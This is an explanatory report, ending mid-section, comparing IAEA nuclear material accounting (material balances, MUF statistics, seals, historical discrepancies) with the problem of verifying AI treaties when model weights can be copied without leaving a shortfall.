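# Nuclear Material Accounting and Copyable AI Models: Verifying a Treaty Without a Conservation Law

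## What nuclear safeguards count, and what an AI model is

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Governments want these checks because civilian nuclear programmes and weapons programmes share much of their technology. The agency's safeguards document of the 1960s, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describes the two technologies as "closely coupled". Inspectors track uranium and plutonium much as an auditor tracks cash. Nobody can duplicate plutonium, so removing a kilogram from a store leaves the store a kilogram short.

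In recent years, researchers, company heads and officials have proposed inspections for artificial intelligence similar to those for nuclear material. Many of the detailed proposals would count the specialised chips that developers use to build AI models. But the finished model is a computer file, which can be copied while the original stays in place. How well inspectors could verify an AI treaty when models can be copied depends on what nuclear accounting does and what a model consists of.

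### What the IAEA counts

Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction in which atomic nuclei split. The two fissile materials that matter most for bombs are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and both are hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and a weapons programme has to raise that share greatly in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor and has to be chemically separated from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes acquiring weapon-usable material as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, with design and assembly relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Inspectors who track them are therefore tracking the part of the weapon that a government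 would have most trouble replacing.

The duty to admit inspectors comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to accept IAEA safeguards. The model text for their safeguards agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. Source material is, roughly, unenriched uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium.

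The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* sets out how safeguards agreements differ between states. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have voluntary-offer agreements, which cover the civilian facilities they put forward. States outside the treaty have agreements that cover specific items. Only the comprehensive agreements of the non-nuclear-weapon states cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. Their objective is the timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity of that material, which is approximately the amount at which the making of a nuclear explosive device can no longer be ruled out.

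The state runs a national system of accounts for its nuclear material and reports to the IAEA. Under the IAEA model text, inspectors verify the state's findings with their own measurements and observations. Verification centres on the material balance, which compares the nuclear material that should be present in a given area over a given period with what inspectors measure.

As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency deliberately spreads its effort unevenly. For a growing number of states, it has worked out how the state could obtain weapon material and how long each route would take, and it sets higher detection goals for routes that are short or that involve highly enriched uranium or plutonium outside used fuel. Thirteen states with little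 nuclear material still had an older protocol that suspends both their duty to send an initial report of all their material and the agency's right to verify it, which leaves inspectors with no starting figure to compare measurements against. Partly because of this protocol, the agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about those states.

The accounts also cover only what somebody has declared. Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared material, and Iraq ran a clandestine weapons programme while a comprehensive agreement was in force. After that discovery and later events in North Korea, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, which extended the search to undeclared material and activities. By mid-2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force. Baker's review found no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol, whereas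 the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That record is encouraging but thin, because it rests on at most a few known attempts at serious violation. It also depends on inspectors having access. In June 2026, after a year in which it could not inspect the Iranian facilities affected by war, the agency told its members that it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium (Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*, 2026, from an Associated Press report).

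### What an AI model is

The AI systems at issue are large neural networks. Each network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies its inputs by are called weights. The weights and a small amount of code make up the model.

Training sets those numbers. The weights start random. A computer runs an example through the network, such as a passage of text whose next word the network must predict, measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then usually train the model further on chosen tasks and on ratings of its answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot replies. During inference the weights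 stay fixed, and the network only computes outputs.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications at once and are installed by the thousand in data centres. During training, the chips must keep exchanging their corrections to the model, so they need fast connections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much higher bandwidth than inference, so low-bandwidth cabling could confine a group of chips to inference.

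Training accounts for most of the cost of making a model. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the computing used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. That is about a millionfold increase. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group estimate that training at a scale significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra, a frontier model of 2026, would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They favour a global pause on such training, and the estimate supports their argument that a pause would be hard to evade, but its order of magnitude fits the trend.

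The result is a fairly small file. Its size is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one, often one or two. In recent years, developers have published models with a few billion to about a trillion weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a single solid-state drive and cross a ten-gigabit network link in under half an hour. Leading companies mostly don't disclose the size of their newest models, so two terabytes is only a rough guide to scale.

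Copying a model takes little computation because it repeats none of the training. The model's numbers already contain the corrections from the whole training run, so a computer that copies them has reproduced the entire product. Running the copy takes chips, though far fewer than training did. At one to two hundred gigabytes of memory per chip, ten to twenty chips can hold a two-terabyte model. Serving it to millions of people takes many more.

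### The question for a treaty

AI chips share several of the properties that make fissile material suitable for inspection. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, frontier developers need them, large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and computing capacity can be measured by verifiers and restricted by governments. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might use unique identifiers to check that a data centre holds the right chips and that none is missing, much as IAEA inspectors do with fuel assemblies.

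Plutonium is both the scarce material a weapons programme has to obtain and the material that explodes. In AI, chips are the scarce input, but the danger lies in the trained model, which is information. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge or a reactor, which makes the dangerous product, than like plutonium. The parallel is loose because a model also needs chips to run, so counting chips is still somewhat useful after training has finished.

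The brief contrasts chips with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. Weights are like data and algorithms in this respect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that anyone who gains access to model weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that govern fissile material. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much higher level of security that weights need.

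Suppose a treaty limits where certain AI models may be kept and who may run them. Two states have each trained such a model and declared a single copy, but one state has secretly made a second. If that state had diverted plutonium instead, an inspector could detect the loss by measuring what was left in the declared store. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so the inspector would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the chips that would run the hidden copy or the network connections through which it left. For some treaty obligations, there may be no measurement that distinguishes the two states.

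A treaty that limits only future training is easier to verify, because a large run ties up a great many chips for a long time, whatever anyone later does with the resulting model. Baker's fairly optimistic conclusion applies to rules on training with industrial quantities of specialised chips, not to models that already exist. Inspectors would verify compliance through mechanisms on the chips themselves. The conclusion depends on substantial preparation, including inspection methods that protect secrets, which engineers still had to develop when Baker wrote.

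### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear weapons policy, say in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI who speak of "nuclear verification" tend to move freely between two practices with different purposes. IAEA safeguards operate within a state and serve to establish that its civilian programme is civilian. Arms control verification operates between states, with the parties to an agreement judging whether each other's behaviour is consistent with the limits they negotiated, such as those on the number of deployed weapons or on testing.

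Arms control has no standard verification method. Panda and McKeon describe verification of the INF Treaty, the American–Soviet ban on a class of missiles, as extremely intrusive, while the system for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty works entirely by remote sensing. The arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow covered missiles and deployed warheads. Baker notes that each side relied on satellites (and presumably spies) to verify some of them, and for others also carried out inspections to check the numbers and locations the other had declared. None of these methods accounted for all the fissile material in either country.

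The distinction matters for AI because many proposals combine an arms control bargain with a safeguards method. An agreement between the United States and China to stay below some scale of training would be a bargain between rivals, each worried about the other. Accounting for every chip in every data centre would be a method from civilian safeguards, and the states that accepted that method in full were those that had renounced nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* calls home to the major players in the AI race, are nuclear-weapon states with voluntary-offer agreements, and comprehensive IAEA accounting has never applied to either. Panda and McKeon caution that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political more than technical, which applies to both arms control and safeguards.

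### Who has made the comparison, and who objects

Nuclear arms control was already a case study for AI governance when Baker took it up in 2023, but Baker found no earlier work that looked closely at verification. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explicitly compare chips with fissile material in *Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that uranium was the linchpin of atomic power and that AI chips now carry a similar strategic weight. They want states to track chips as they track the ingredients of weapons, and they treat protecting model weights as a separate information security problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* develops the comparison piece by piece, matching chip registries to material accounts, power monitoring to environmental sampling, and controls on the chip supply chain to limits on enrichment.

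Company heads have used looser versions of the analogy. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which appears in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Panda and Christopher David LaRoche report that Sam Altman of OpenAI often points to the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could be turned into weapons. Amodei compares the model to plutonium, while others compare the chip to it, and copying causes the most trouble for his version.

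Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, examine what the analogy between AI and nuclear technology captures and misses. LaRoche and Panda hold that inspectors can track and account for nuclear material far better than for the components of AI, and that private companies, which build most AI, move faster than states can regulate them. In their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the analogy useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, and quotes two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

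## How a nuclear material balance detects diversion

The material balance grew out of inspections that began before the IAEA was founded in 1957. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace these inspections to countries that exported reactors and fuel and sent their own inspectors to check that buyers used them peacefully. Over time the inspectors began to examine accounts of the material, send samples to a laboratory at home and make measurements on site. The IAEA later took over many of these inspections and built on their methods.

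### Books, counts and measurements

The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by area. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a material balance area as one where people can determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the quantity inside. The agency sets the boundaries using design information from the state. A fuel store might be a single area, while a plant that handles powder or liquid may have several. Each area has key measurement points, such as a tank that all the incoming liquid passes through, where the material is in a form that people can measure.

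Whenever material enters or leaves the area, the plant's operator records the change by batch. A batch is a portion of material that a single set of measurements describes. The entries are in grams of plutonium or, for enriched uranium, in grams of total uranium and of its fissile isotopes. Increases include imports, deliveries from other areas and plutonium newly made in a reactor. Decreases include exports, shipments, measured waste and material that nuclear reactions have used up. The book inventory is the last physical count plus the increases since then, minus the decreases.

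The operator takes a physical inventory, normally once a year, by measuring or estimating every batch on hand and adding up the results. The time between two inventories is the material balance period. After each inventory, the state sends the IAEA an itemised list of the material's type, quantity, location and form, with any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

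Inspectors arrive during the inventory or soon after it, compare the list with the records, weigh containers and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. They can also measure plutonium without opening its container. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so an instrument that counts neutrons arriving close together can estimate the amount inside. The heat that plutonium gives off provides another measure. Inspectors also check the operator's instruments, for example by having the operator measure standards provided by the IAEA.

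The books and the count meet in one equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. If an area starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280, its book inventory is 520 kilograms. If the operator finds 519, MUF is one kilogram. MUF is negative when the operator finds more material than the book inventory.

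An operator who wants to hide a diversion can keep accurate books and hope that the shortfall passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The operator can instead falsify the count, for example by declaring that an emptied canister is still full. MUF then stays at zero, and inspectors can find the loss only by measuring that canister themselves. The IAEA calls this diversion into D, after the statistic for differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements. An operator can also overstate the amount discarded as waste, which lowers the book inventory to match what is left. Inspectors therefore have to verify the entries for waste and other losses as well as the material in storage.

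### A store of sealed canisters

The simplest case is a store of items that nobody opens. Suppose it contains 500 sealed canisters, each holding two kilograms of plutonium. Under IAEA practice, MUF for such an area should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. If the operator took eight kilograms by removing four canisters, an inspector could discover the theft by counting the remaining 496.

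A more careful operator would leave four dummy canisters in their place. The count would then be correct, and inspectors would have to measure the contents of some of the 500 canisters to detect the diversion. If they choose canisters at random and leave a fraction f unmeasured, the chance of missing all four dummies is about f⁴. To keep that chance down to 10 per cent, f has to be about 0.56, so inspectors have to measure about 44 per cent of the store.

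The IAEA's formula for the sample size uses the same reasoning:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D the smallest number of defective items that would add up to the amount of concern. With N = 500, β = 0.1 and D = 4, inspectors must measure 219 canisters for a 90 per cent chance of detection. The IAEA also commonly works with detection probabilities of 50 and 20 per cent, which require measuring 80 and 28 canisters respectively.

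The operator could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 canisters. A random sample of 80 would then almost certainly include at least one of them, but the inspector's instrument would have to be precise enough to detect a 10 per cent shortfall. IAEA inspectors therefore check many items quickly for missing contents and measure a smaller number precisely for slight shortfalls.

### A plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year

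In a reprocessing plant, workers dissolve used fuel in acid. The plutonium then moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so there are no sealed items to count, and some of it sticks to the equipment or ends up in the waste. Every term in the balance comes from measurements with some error, so even an honest operator will report a nonzero MUF.

Sigma is the standard deviation that MUF would have from measurement error alone. Analysts calculate it by combining the uncertainties in all four terms of the equation. The IAEA lists the uncertainty it expects at each type of plant as a share of the material in the balance: 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. It expects 4 per cent for separate scrap stores and 25 per cent for separate waste stores.

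Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and closes its balance annually. For simplicity, assume the operator empties the equipment before each inventory, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the flow through the plant. If that uncertainty is 1 per cent of the flow, sigma is 80 kilograms. If nobody takes any plutonium, MUF will vary around zero from year to year and fall between −80 and +80 kilograms in about two years out of three.

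Inspectors then need an alarm level, a value of MUF above which they treat the shortfall as a possible loss. The false alarm probability is the chance that MUF exceeds this level when nothing is missing, and the detection probability is the chance that it does so when a given amount is missing. Raising the level reduces false alarms but also makes real losses less likely to be detected. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm level of 1.645 sigma, about 132 kilograms, gives a false alarm probability of 5 per cent.

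For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the true loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 sigma. Otherwise, measurement error would too often bring the observed MUF below the alarm level. The detectable loss is therefore 3.29 sigma, or about 3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms, which is 33 significant quantities of plutonium at 8 kilograms each.

This test could barely detect a diversion of 8 kilograms, which would shift the expected MUF by a tenth of a sigma and raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6. Lowering the alarm level enough to detect 8 kilograms with 95 per cent probability would cause false alarms in about 94 per cent of years without diversion. With a stricter false alarm rate, such as the 1 per cent that the IAEA gives as an example, the detectable loss would rise to about 318 kilograms.

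Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar estimate in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller used the same 1 per cent uncertainty, the same 3.29 multiplier and an annual inventory, and arrived at 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. The slightly lower figure corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms instead of 8,000. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on a proposed nuclear trade agreement with Japan reports the American nuclear regulator's concern that 200 to 300 kilograms a year could remain unaccounted for. This range is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the testimony also starts from an uncertainty of 1 per cent.

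The conclusion therefore depends on that 1 per cent figure. The IAEA set its expected values in the 1970s, based on operating experience, as a standard that plants could achieve in normal operation. A modern plant may do better. Lyman, writing while Rokkasho was in start-up tests, found no claim in reports on its safeguards system that inspectors could meet the IAEA's detection goals there. He also writes that the agency had earlier adopted a looser goal for large plants, based on what measurement could achieve, and then dropped it. Lyman thinks dropping it may have been a way to conceal poor performance, though others have presented it as a tightening of standards.

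More frequent balances would make a sudden theft much easier to detect. The example plant handles about 154 kilograms in a week. One per cent of this is 1.5 kilograms, so the detectable loss falls to about 5 kilograms, less than a significant quantity. Miller also found that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt diversion of one significant quantity. But Lyman notes that a physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. In near-real-time accountancy, operators instead estimate the contents of each vessel while the plant runs, and these estimates add further errors.

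A slow theft is harder to catch, because eight kilograms over a year is about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly sigma. Analysts can add up the weekly results, and errors that vary at random will partly cancel. But a badly calibrated tank repeats the same error every week, and adding more weeks doesn't remove it. If most of the 1 per cent error is of this kind, a year of weekly balances leaves an uncertainty close to the original 80 kilograms.

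### Gains and losses inside a reactor

The balance relies on a conservation law that is only approximately true of nuclear material. A running reactor splits uranium-235 into lighter elements and turns some uranium-238 into plutonium. Even in storage, plutonium-241 decays into americium, which does not count towards the plutonium balance.

The accounts record new plutonium as an increase, which the IAEA calls nuclear production, and burned or decayed material as a decrease, called nuclear loss. The operator works out the amounts from the reactor's records, mainly the heat it has produced. Splitting about one gram of material releases roughly one megawatt-day of heat, so a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power uses up about three kilograms of fissile material a day. The operator then also uses the fuel's composition and its time in the reactor to calculate the plutonium produced.

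These entries are estimates, and at first nobody checks them by dissolving and analysing the fuel. If the fuel later goes to a reprocessing plant, workers measure its plutonium at the input tank. The shipper/receiver difference is the gap between the amount the reactor operator stated and the amount the plant measures. A large gap may come from a poor calculation at the reactor, a measurement error at the plant or a real loss.

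Calculated entries also assume that the reactor contained only the declared fuel. Carlson and colleagues describe how a state could put undeclared uranium into or around the core to make plutonium. The extra plutonium would not be recorded, and the balance for the declared fuel could still close. Inspectors have to detect such misuse in other ways. At research reactors, for example, they can measure the coolant's temperature and flow to calculate the reactor's true power, which can indicate whether the operator has been irradiating hidden targets. The balance also doesn't cover undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

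### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors are not always present, and some material is difficult or impractical to measure. Containment and surveillance partly make up for these limits. Containment consists of walls, containers and other structures that prevent anyone from reaching or moving the material undetected. Surveillance is observation by inspectors or by cameras and other recording devices. Both are meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, which means that inspectors can still rely on an earlier measurement because they have evidence that nobody has touched the material since.

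A seal joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can open it without breaking the seal or the container. Passive seals are single-use and carry unique markings, while active seals have a battery-powered circuit that records every opening. If the inspector in the canister example finds the seals, the canisters and the attachments between them intact, the inspector can rely on earlier measurements of the contents and remeasure fewer canisters.

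Inspectors rely heavily on this method at reactors. The fuel comes in discrete assemblies, and Carlson and colleagues explain that inspectors can conclude that nobody has diverted the fuel if they confirm that it remains at the reactor. Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors can't examine the fuel in a closed core, so they depend on a seal from the previous inspection until the core opens again. Inspectors can check used fuel in a cooling pool by the blue glow that its radiation produces in the water. At some reactors that refuel while running, radiation detectors count the fuel bundles as they leave for the storage bay.

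In plants that handle powders and liquids, barriers and cameras help ensure that all material passes through the measurement points. They also help detect borrowing, in which two plants move the same material back and forth so that inspectors count it at both. To counter borrowing, the IAEA can also inspect both plants at the same time or within a short period.

Seals and cameras do not measure how much material is present, so without an earlier measurement, even a perfect seal proves only that an unknown quantity stayed where it was. A broken seal or a failed camera may have an innocent explanation, and the IAEA treats remeasuring the material as the final way to settle the matter. For material that is especially difficult to verify, it normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that one failure doesn't force inspectors to measure everything again.

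### When large amounts went missing from the books

Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, collected several cases in a draft paper for a 2005 conference. He wrote as a critic, arguing that plants of this kind shouldn't operate unless inspectors could reliably detect every significant diversion, but his cases are specific.

Soon after a plutonium fuel plant opened in Tokai, Japan, in 1988, powder stuck to the inside of its equipment. This material, called hold-up, is hard to measure because it is spread over surfaces and inside cracks. The operator and American specialists built an instrument to measure it in place, with an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994, the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kilograms. Fifteen per cent of that is about 10 kilograms, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment,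 the instrument's measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the enclosed work chambers and recover the plutonium for laboratory analysis. The operator resisted until 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, made the discrepancy public. The operator then shut down the plant, cleaned out or replaced the equipment at a cost of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kilograms. Most of the discrepancy was therefore hold-up, which the operator resolved by returning the plutonium to a form that people could measure. The remaining MUF could still have exceeded a significant quantity.

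Scrap at the same site posed a similar problem. According to press reports, it contained 100 to 150 kilograms of plutonium, but much of it was impure, and instruments could measure heavily contaminated scrap only to within 10 to 50 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, the uncertainty for 150 kilograms would be 15 kilograms, and a loss would have to exceed six significant quantities before inspectors could detect it with 95 per cent confidence. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse it. Lyman found no public account of the result.

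At Tokai's reprocessing plant, the discrepancy was a shipper/receiver difference. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that it had reached 206 kilograms since the plant opened in 1977, nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant was estimated to have processed. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal cladding left over from the fuel and 29 to decay into americium, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Some loss to decay is certain, and the process is well understood. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amounts in waste and cladding so precisely, since plutonium there is hard to measure.

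Resolving a discrepancy can also take years. In 2002, inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, reported an unacceptable MUF at a plutonium plant in Cadarache, France. The operator attributed it to differences between measurements and to old, poorly described material. Euratom had accepted the explanation by September 2004.

The British case at Sellafield involved a real loss of material from the process. In February 2005, the site's annual audit showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kilograms. The operator said this did not mean that anyone had removed material. At the example plant above, a shortfall of this size would be well within one sigma, so it would be weak evidence either way about whether plutonium was missing.

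In May 2005, the public learned that a broken pipe at Sellafield's Thorp reprocessing plant had leaked for about nine months. The spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium and 19 tonnes of uranium. An abnormal shipper/receiver difference alerted the plant's accountants in March, before the safety instruments detected the problem, and staff confirmed the leak a month later. The accounts did detect a real loss, but only about eight months after it began. Lyman found no indication that Euratom's inspectors had noticed sooner, although they had access to the plant's data and ran their own statistical tests. The operator and Euratom had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational in 2001.

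Lyman reports no diversion in any of these cases, but he gives little reason to believe that the accounts alone could have ruled one out while the shortfalls remained unexplained. The operators had the access needed to find the material, and inspectors relied on them to shut down equipment, recover deposits or process scrap. The designers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited the system's success to open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. A state diverting plutonium would have strong reason to withhold that cooperation.

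Better methods have long existed in theory. The NPPP (2014), a nuclear proliferation research project at the University of Texas, said they had not been adopted because of cost, concerns about national sovereignty and the nuclear industry's opposition to intrusive inspections. It recommended freezing the expansion of reprocessing to limit the number of plants where measurement error could hide a bomb's worth of material.

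### The conditions that make the balance work

Although the balance is imprecise, inspectors can use it to find evidence of a diversion by measuring the material that remains. This works because plutonium and uranium meet four conditions.

Quantities of nuclear material can be added together. Two kilograms of plutonium in one canister and three in another make five kilograms, whether the plutonium is a metal, a powder or a liquid. Accountants can therefore combine thousands of batches into one total and subtract it from another to get a meaningful remainder in the MUF equation.

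Inspectors can measure nuclear material without relying on the operator's word, by weighing a container, analysing a sample or counting neutrons. The Tokai scrap was a problem because, although the material was there, nobody could measure it well enough to say how much there was.

Plutonium is created only by known processes, in practice by irradiating uranium, usually in a reactor, which needs fuel and gives off a lot of heat. Inspectors can estimate how much a declared reactor should have made and look for signs of undeclared production. If anyone could make plutonium in an ordinary workshop, an operator could refill a depleted store before each inspection.

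An operator who takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store has to leave the store 8 kilograms short or replace them with plutonium from somewhere else. If the operator replaces them, the books will balance, but the operator has given up as much plutonium as it took.

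## Why copying a model leaves no shortfall

A data centre operator who loses one copy of an AI model can replace it from any other copy without using that copy up. Weights therefore fail the last of the four conditions that the nuclear material balance depends on. They also fail the other three, though less completely. In one respect, however, they are easier to measure than plutonium.

### The four conditions applied to weights

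Accountants can add up grams of plutonium from different canisters because every gram counts towards a bomb. A total of files or bytes wouldn't measure anything a treaty would want to limit, because a state with one copy of a model can make another in under an hour. Nobody can divide a model like a store of plutonium either, because an arbitrary half of the weights computes nothing useful. How much work a state can do with a model depends mostly on the chips it has to run it, which inspectors would have to count separately.

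Model weights are exact numbers, so a computer can read a trillion of them without error, whereas every plutonium measurement has some error. But an operator who controls the computer an inspector uses can present a different file. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count this among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's models. They suggest checking that the weights under evaluation are the ones in use with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. They add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Even a perfect reading of one file doesn't show how many identical copies exist elsewhere.

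Plutonium comes only from a few known, conspicuous processes. Training a frontier model is also conspicuous, and it remains the normal way to produce the first copy of a new model. Any ordinary computer with a large enough drive can make later copies.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue more broadly that because people can copy software and technical knowledge indefinitely, AI has no input equivalent to plutonium that a group of governments could withhold from everyone else. They also argue that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical governance. Their argument concerns whether outsiders can obtain the technology, but the accounting problem arises even when they can't. A company that keeps a model on a single well-guarded machine can still copy it without leaving a shortfall.

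### A balance with an eleventh copy

Suppose a facility holds ten copies of one model on ten sealed and numbered drives. The facility is an item area, like the store of plutonium canisters, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. The equation is still MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, with copies in place of kilograms. During the year, someone copies the model onto an eleventh drive and takes that drive away.

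| What happens during the year | PB | X | Y | PE | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the drives | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Someone takes one of the ten drives | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Someone makes and removes an eleventh copy, and nobody records it | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Someone makes and removes an eleventh copy, and the operator records both events | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The balance does detect the theft of a drive, but the facility could replace the missing drive with a new one holding the same model. In the plutonium store, an inspector could expose a dummy canister by measuring its contents, whereas the replacement drive would contain the real model, so the inspector would have to notice that the drive itself was new.

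If a facility holds ten copies of a model and someone makes an eleventh and removes it, every term in the material balance is the same as in a year when nothing happened. Recording the new copy and its theft would not create a shortfall either. The IAEA's accounts have one entry for newly produced material and another for losses such as theft, so an operator who used both would add one copy and subtract one, leaving the balance unchanged.

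Sampling can't detect copying, because it reveals a diversion only if some items are defective, and copying leaves none of the drives defective. Inspectors could examine all ten drives bit by bit and find nothing wrong.

The statistical test for bulk plants fails for the same reason. With the alarm level at 1.645 sigma, the chance of an alarm after someone has removed an amount L is

P(alarm) = Φ(kL/σ − 1.645)

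Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and k is the share of the removed amount that appears as a shortfall. For plutonium, k is 1, so the chance of an alarm rises with the amount taken. For copied weights, k is 0, so the chance of an alarm stays at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate however many copies someone takes. Better instruments reduce sigma and make smaller plutonium losses detectable, but they don't help detect copying because k is still 0.

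Copying a model is more like secretly producing plutonium in a declared reactor than stealing material from a store, because neither copying nor secret production leaves a shortfall in the accounts. But secret production requires irradiating hidden uranium in a reactor for a long time, while a file can be copied quickly onto a drive.

### How cheap copying is, and what traces it leaves

Copying a trained model is nearly free. If a model cost $100 million to train and a drive to hold it costs $200, the second copy costs one five-hundred-thousandth as much as the first. A second 8 kilograms of plutonium would take roughly as much reactor time and chemical processing as the first 8. Copying two terabytes occupies a network link or a drive for some minutes, and a transfer that large may stand out on a link that normally carries only text, which is why some proposals limit the data that can leave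 a data centre. Using the copy also takes chips, but none of these requirements would deter a state that had already paid for the training.

Copying a model's weights doesn't change them, but it can leave traces in the systems around them. Computers can log who opened a file and when, and network equipment can record how much data passed through it. A company's security staff may well catch a copier from these records, but they may also miss one. According to SecurityWeek, a trade publication, advanced attackers can take weights without altering the original file, possibly without anyone noticing.

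The lack of a shortfall matters when the inspected party keeps the logs. Nuclear operators also keep their own books, but an operator who falsifies them has to make the entries agree with material that inspectors can measure. If an administrator at a model facility copies a model and deletes the record, the edited log still agrees with the untouched original. To detect the copy, the inspector would need a record that the administrator couldn't edit.

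Baker proposes a tamper-evident log of AI chips' activity for checking very large training runs. This would help little in detecting copying, because an ordinary processor can copy a file from one drive to another without using an AI chip. The log would have no entry for the transfer, though it might later have entries for running the copy, if the holder ran it on chips that inspectors knew about.

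### Which files count as the same model

In the example so far, everyone has agreed on what counts as a copy. The usual tool for comparing files is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same hash for the standard hash functions in use. If a file's hash matches the one in a declaration, an inspector can be practically certain that the file is identical to the declared one.

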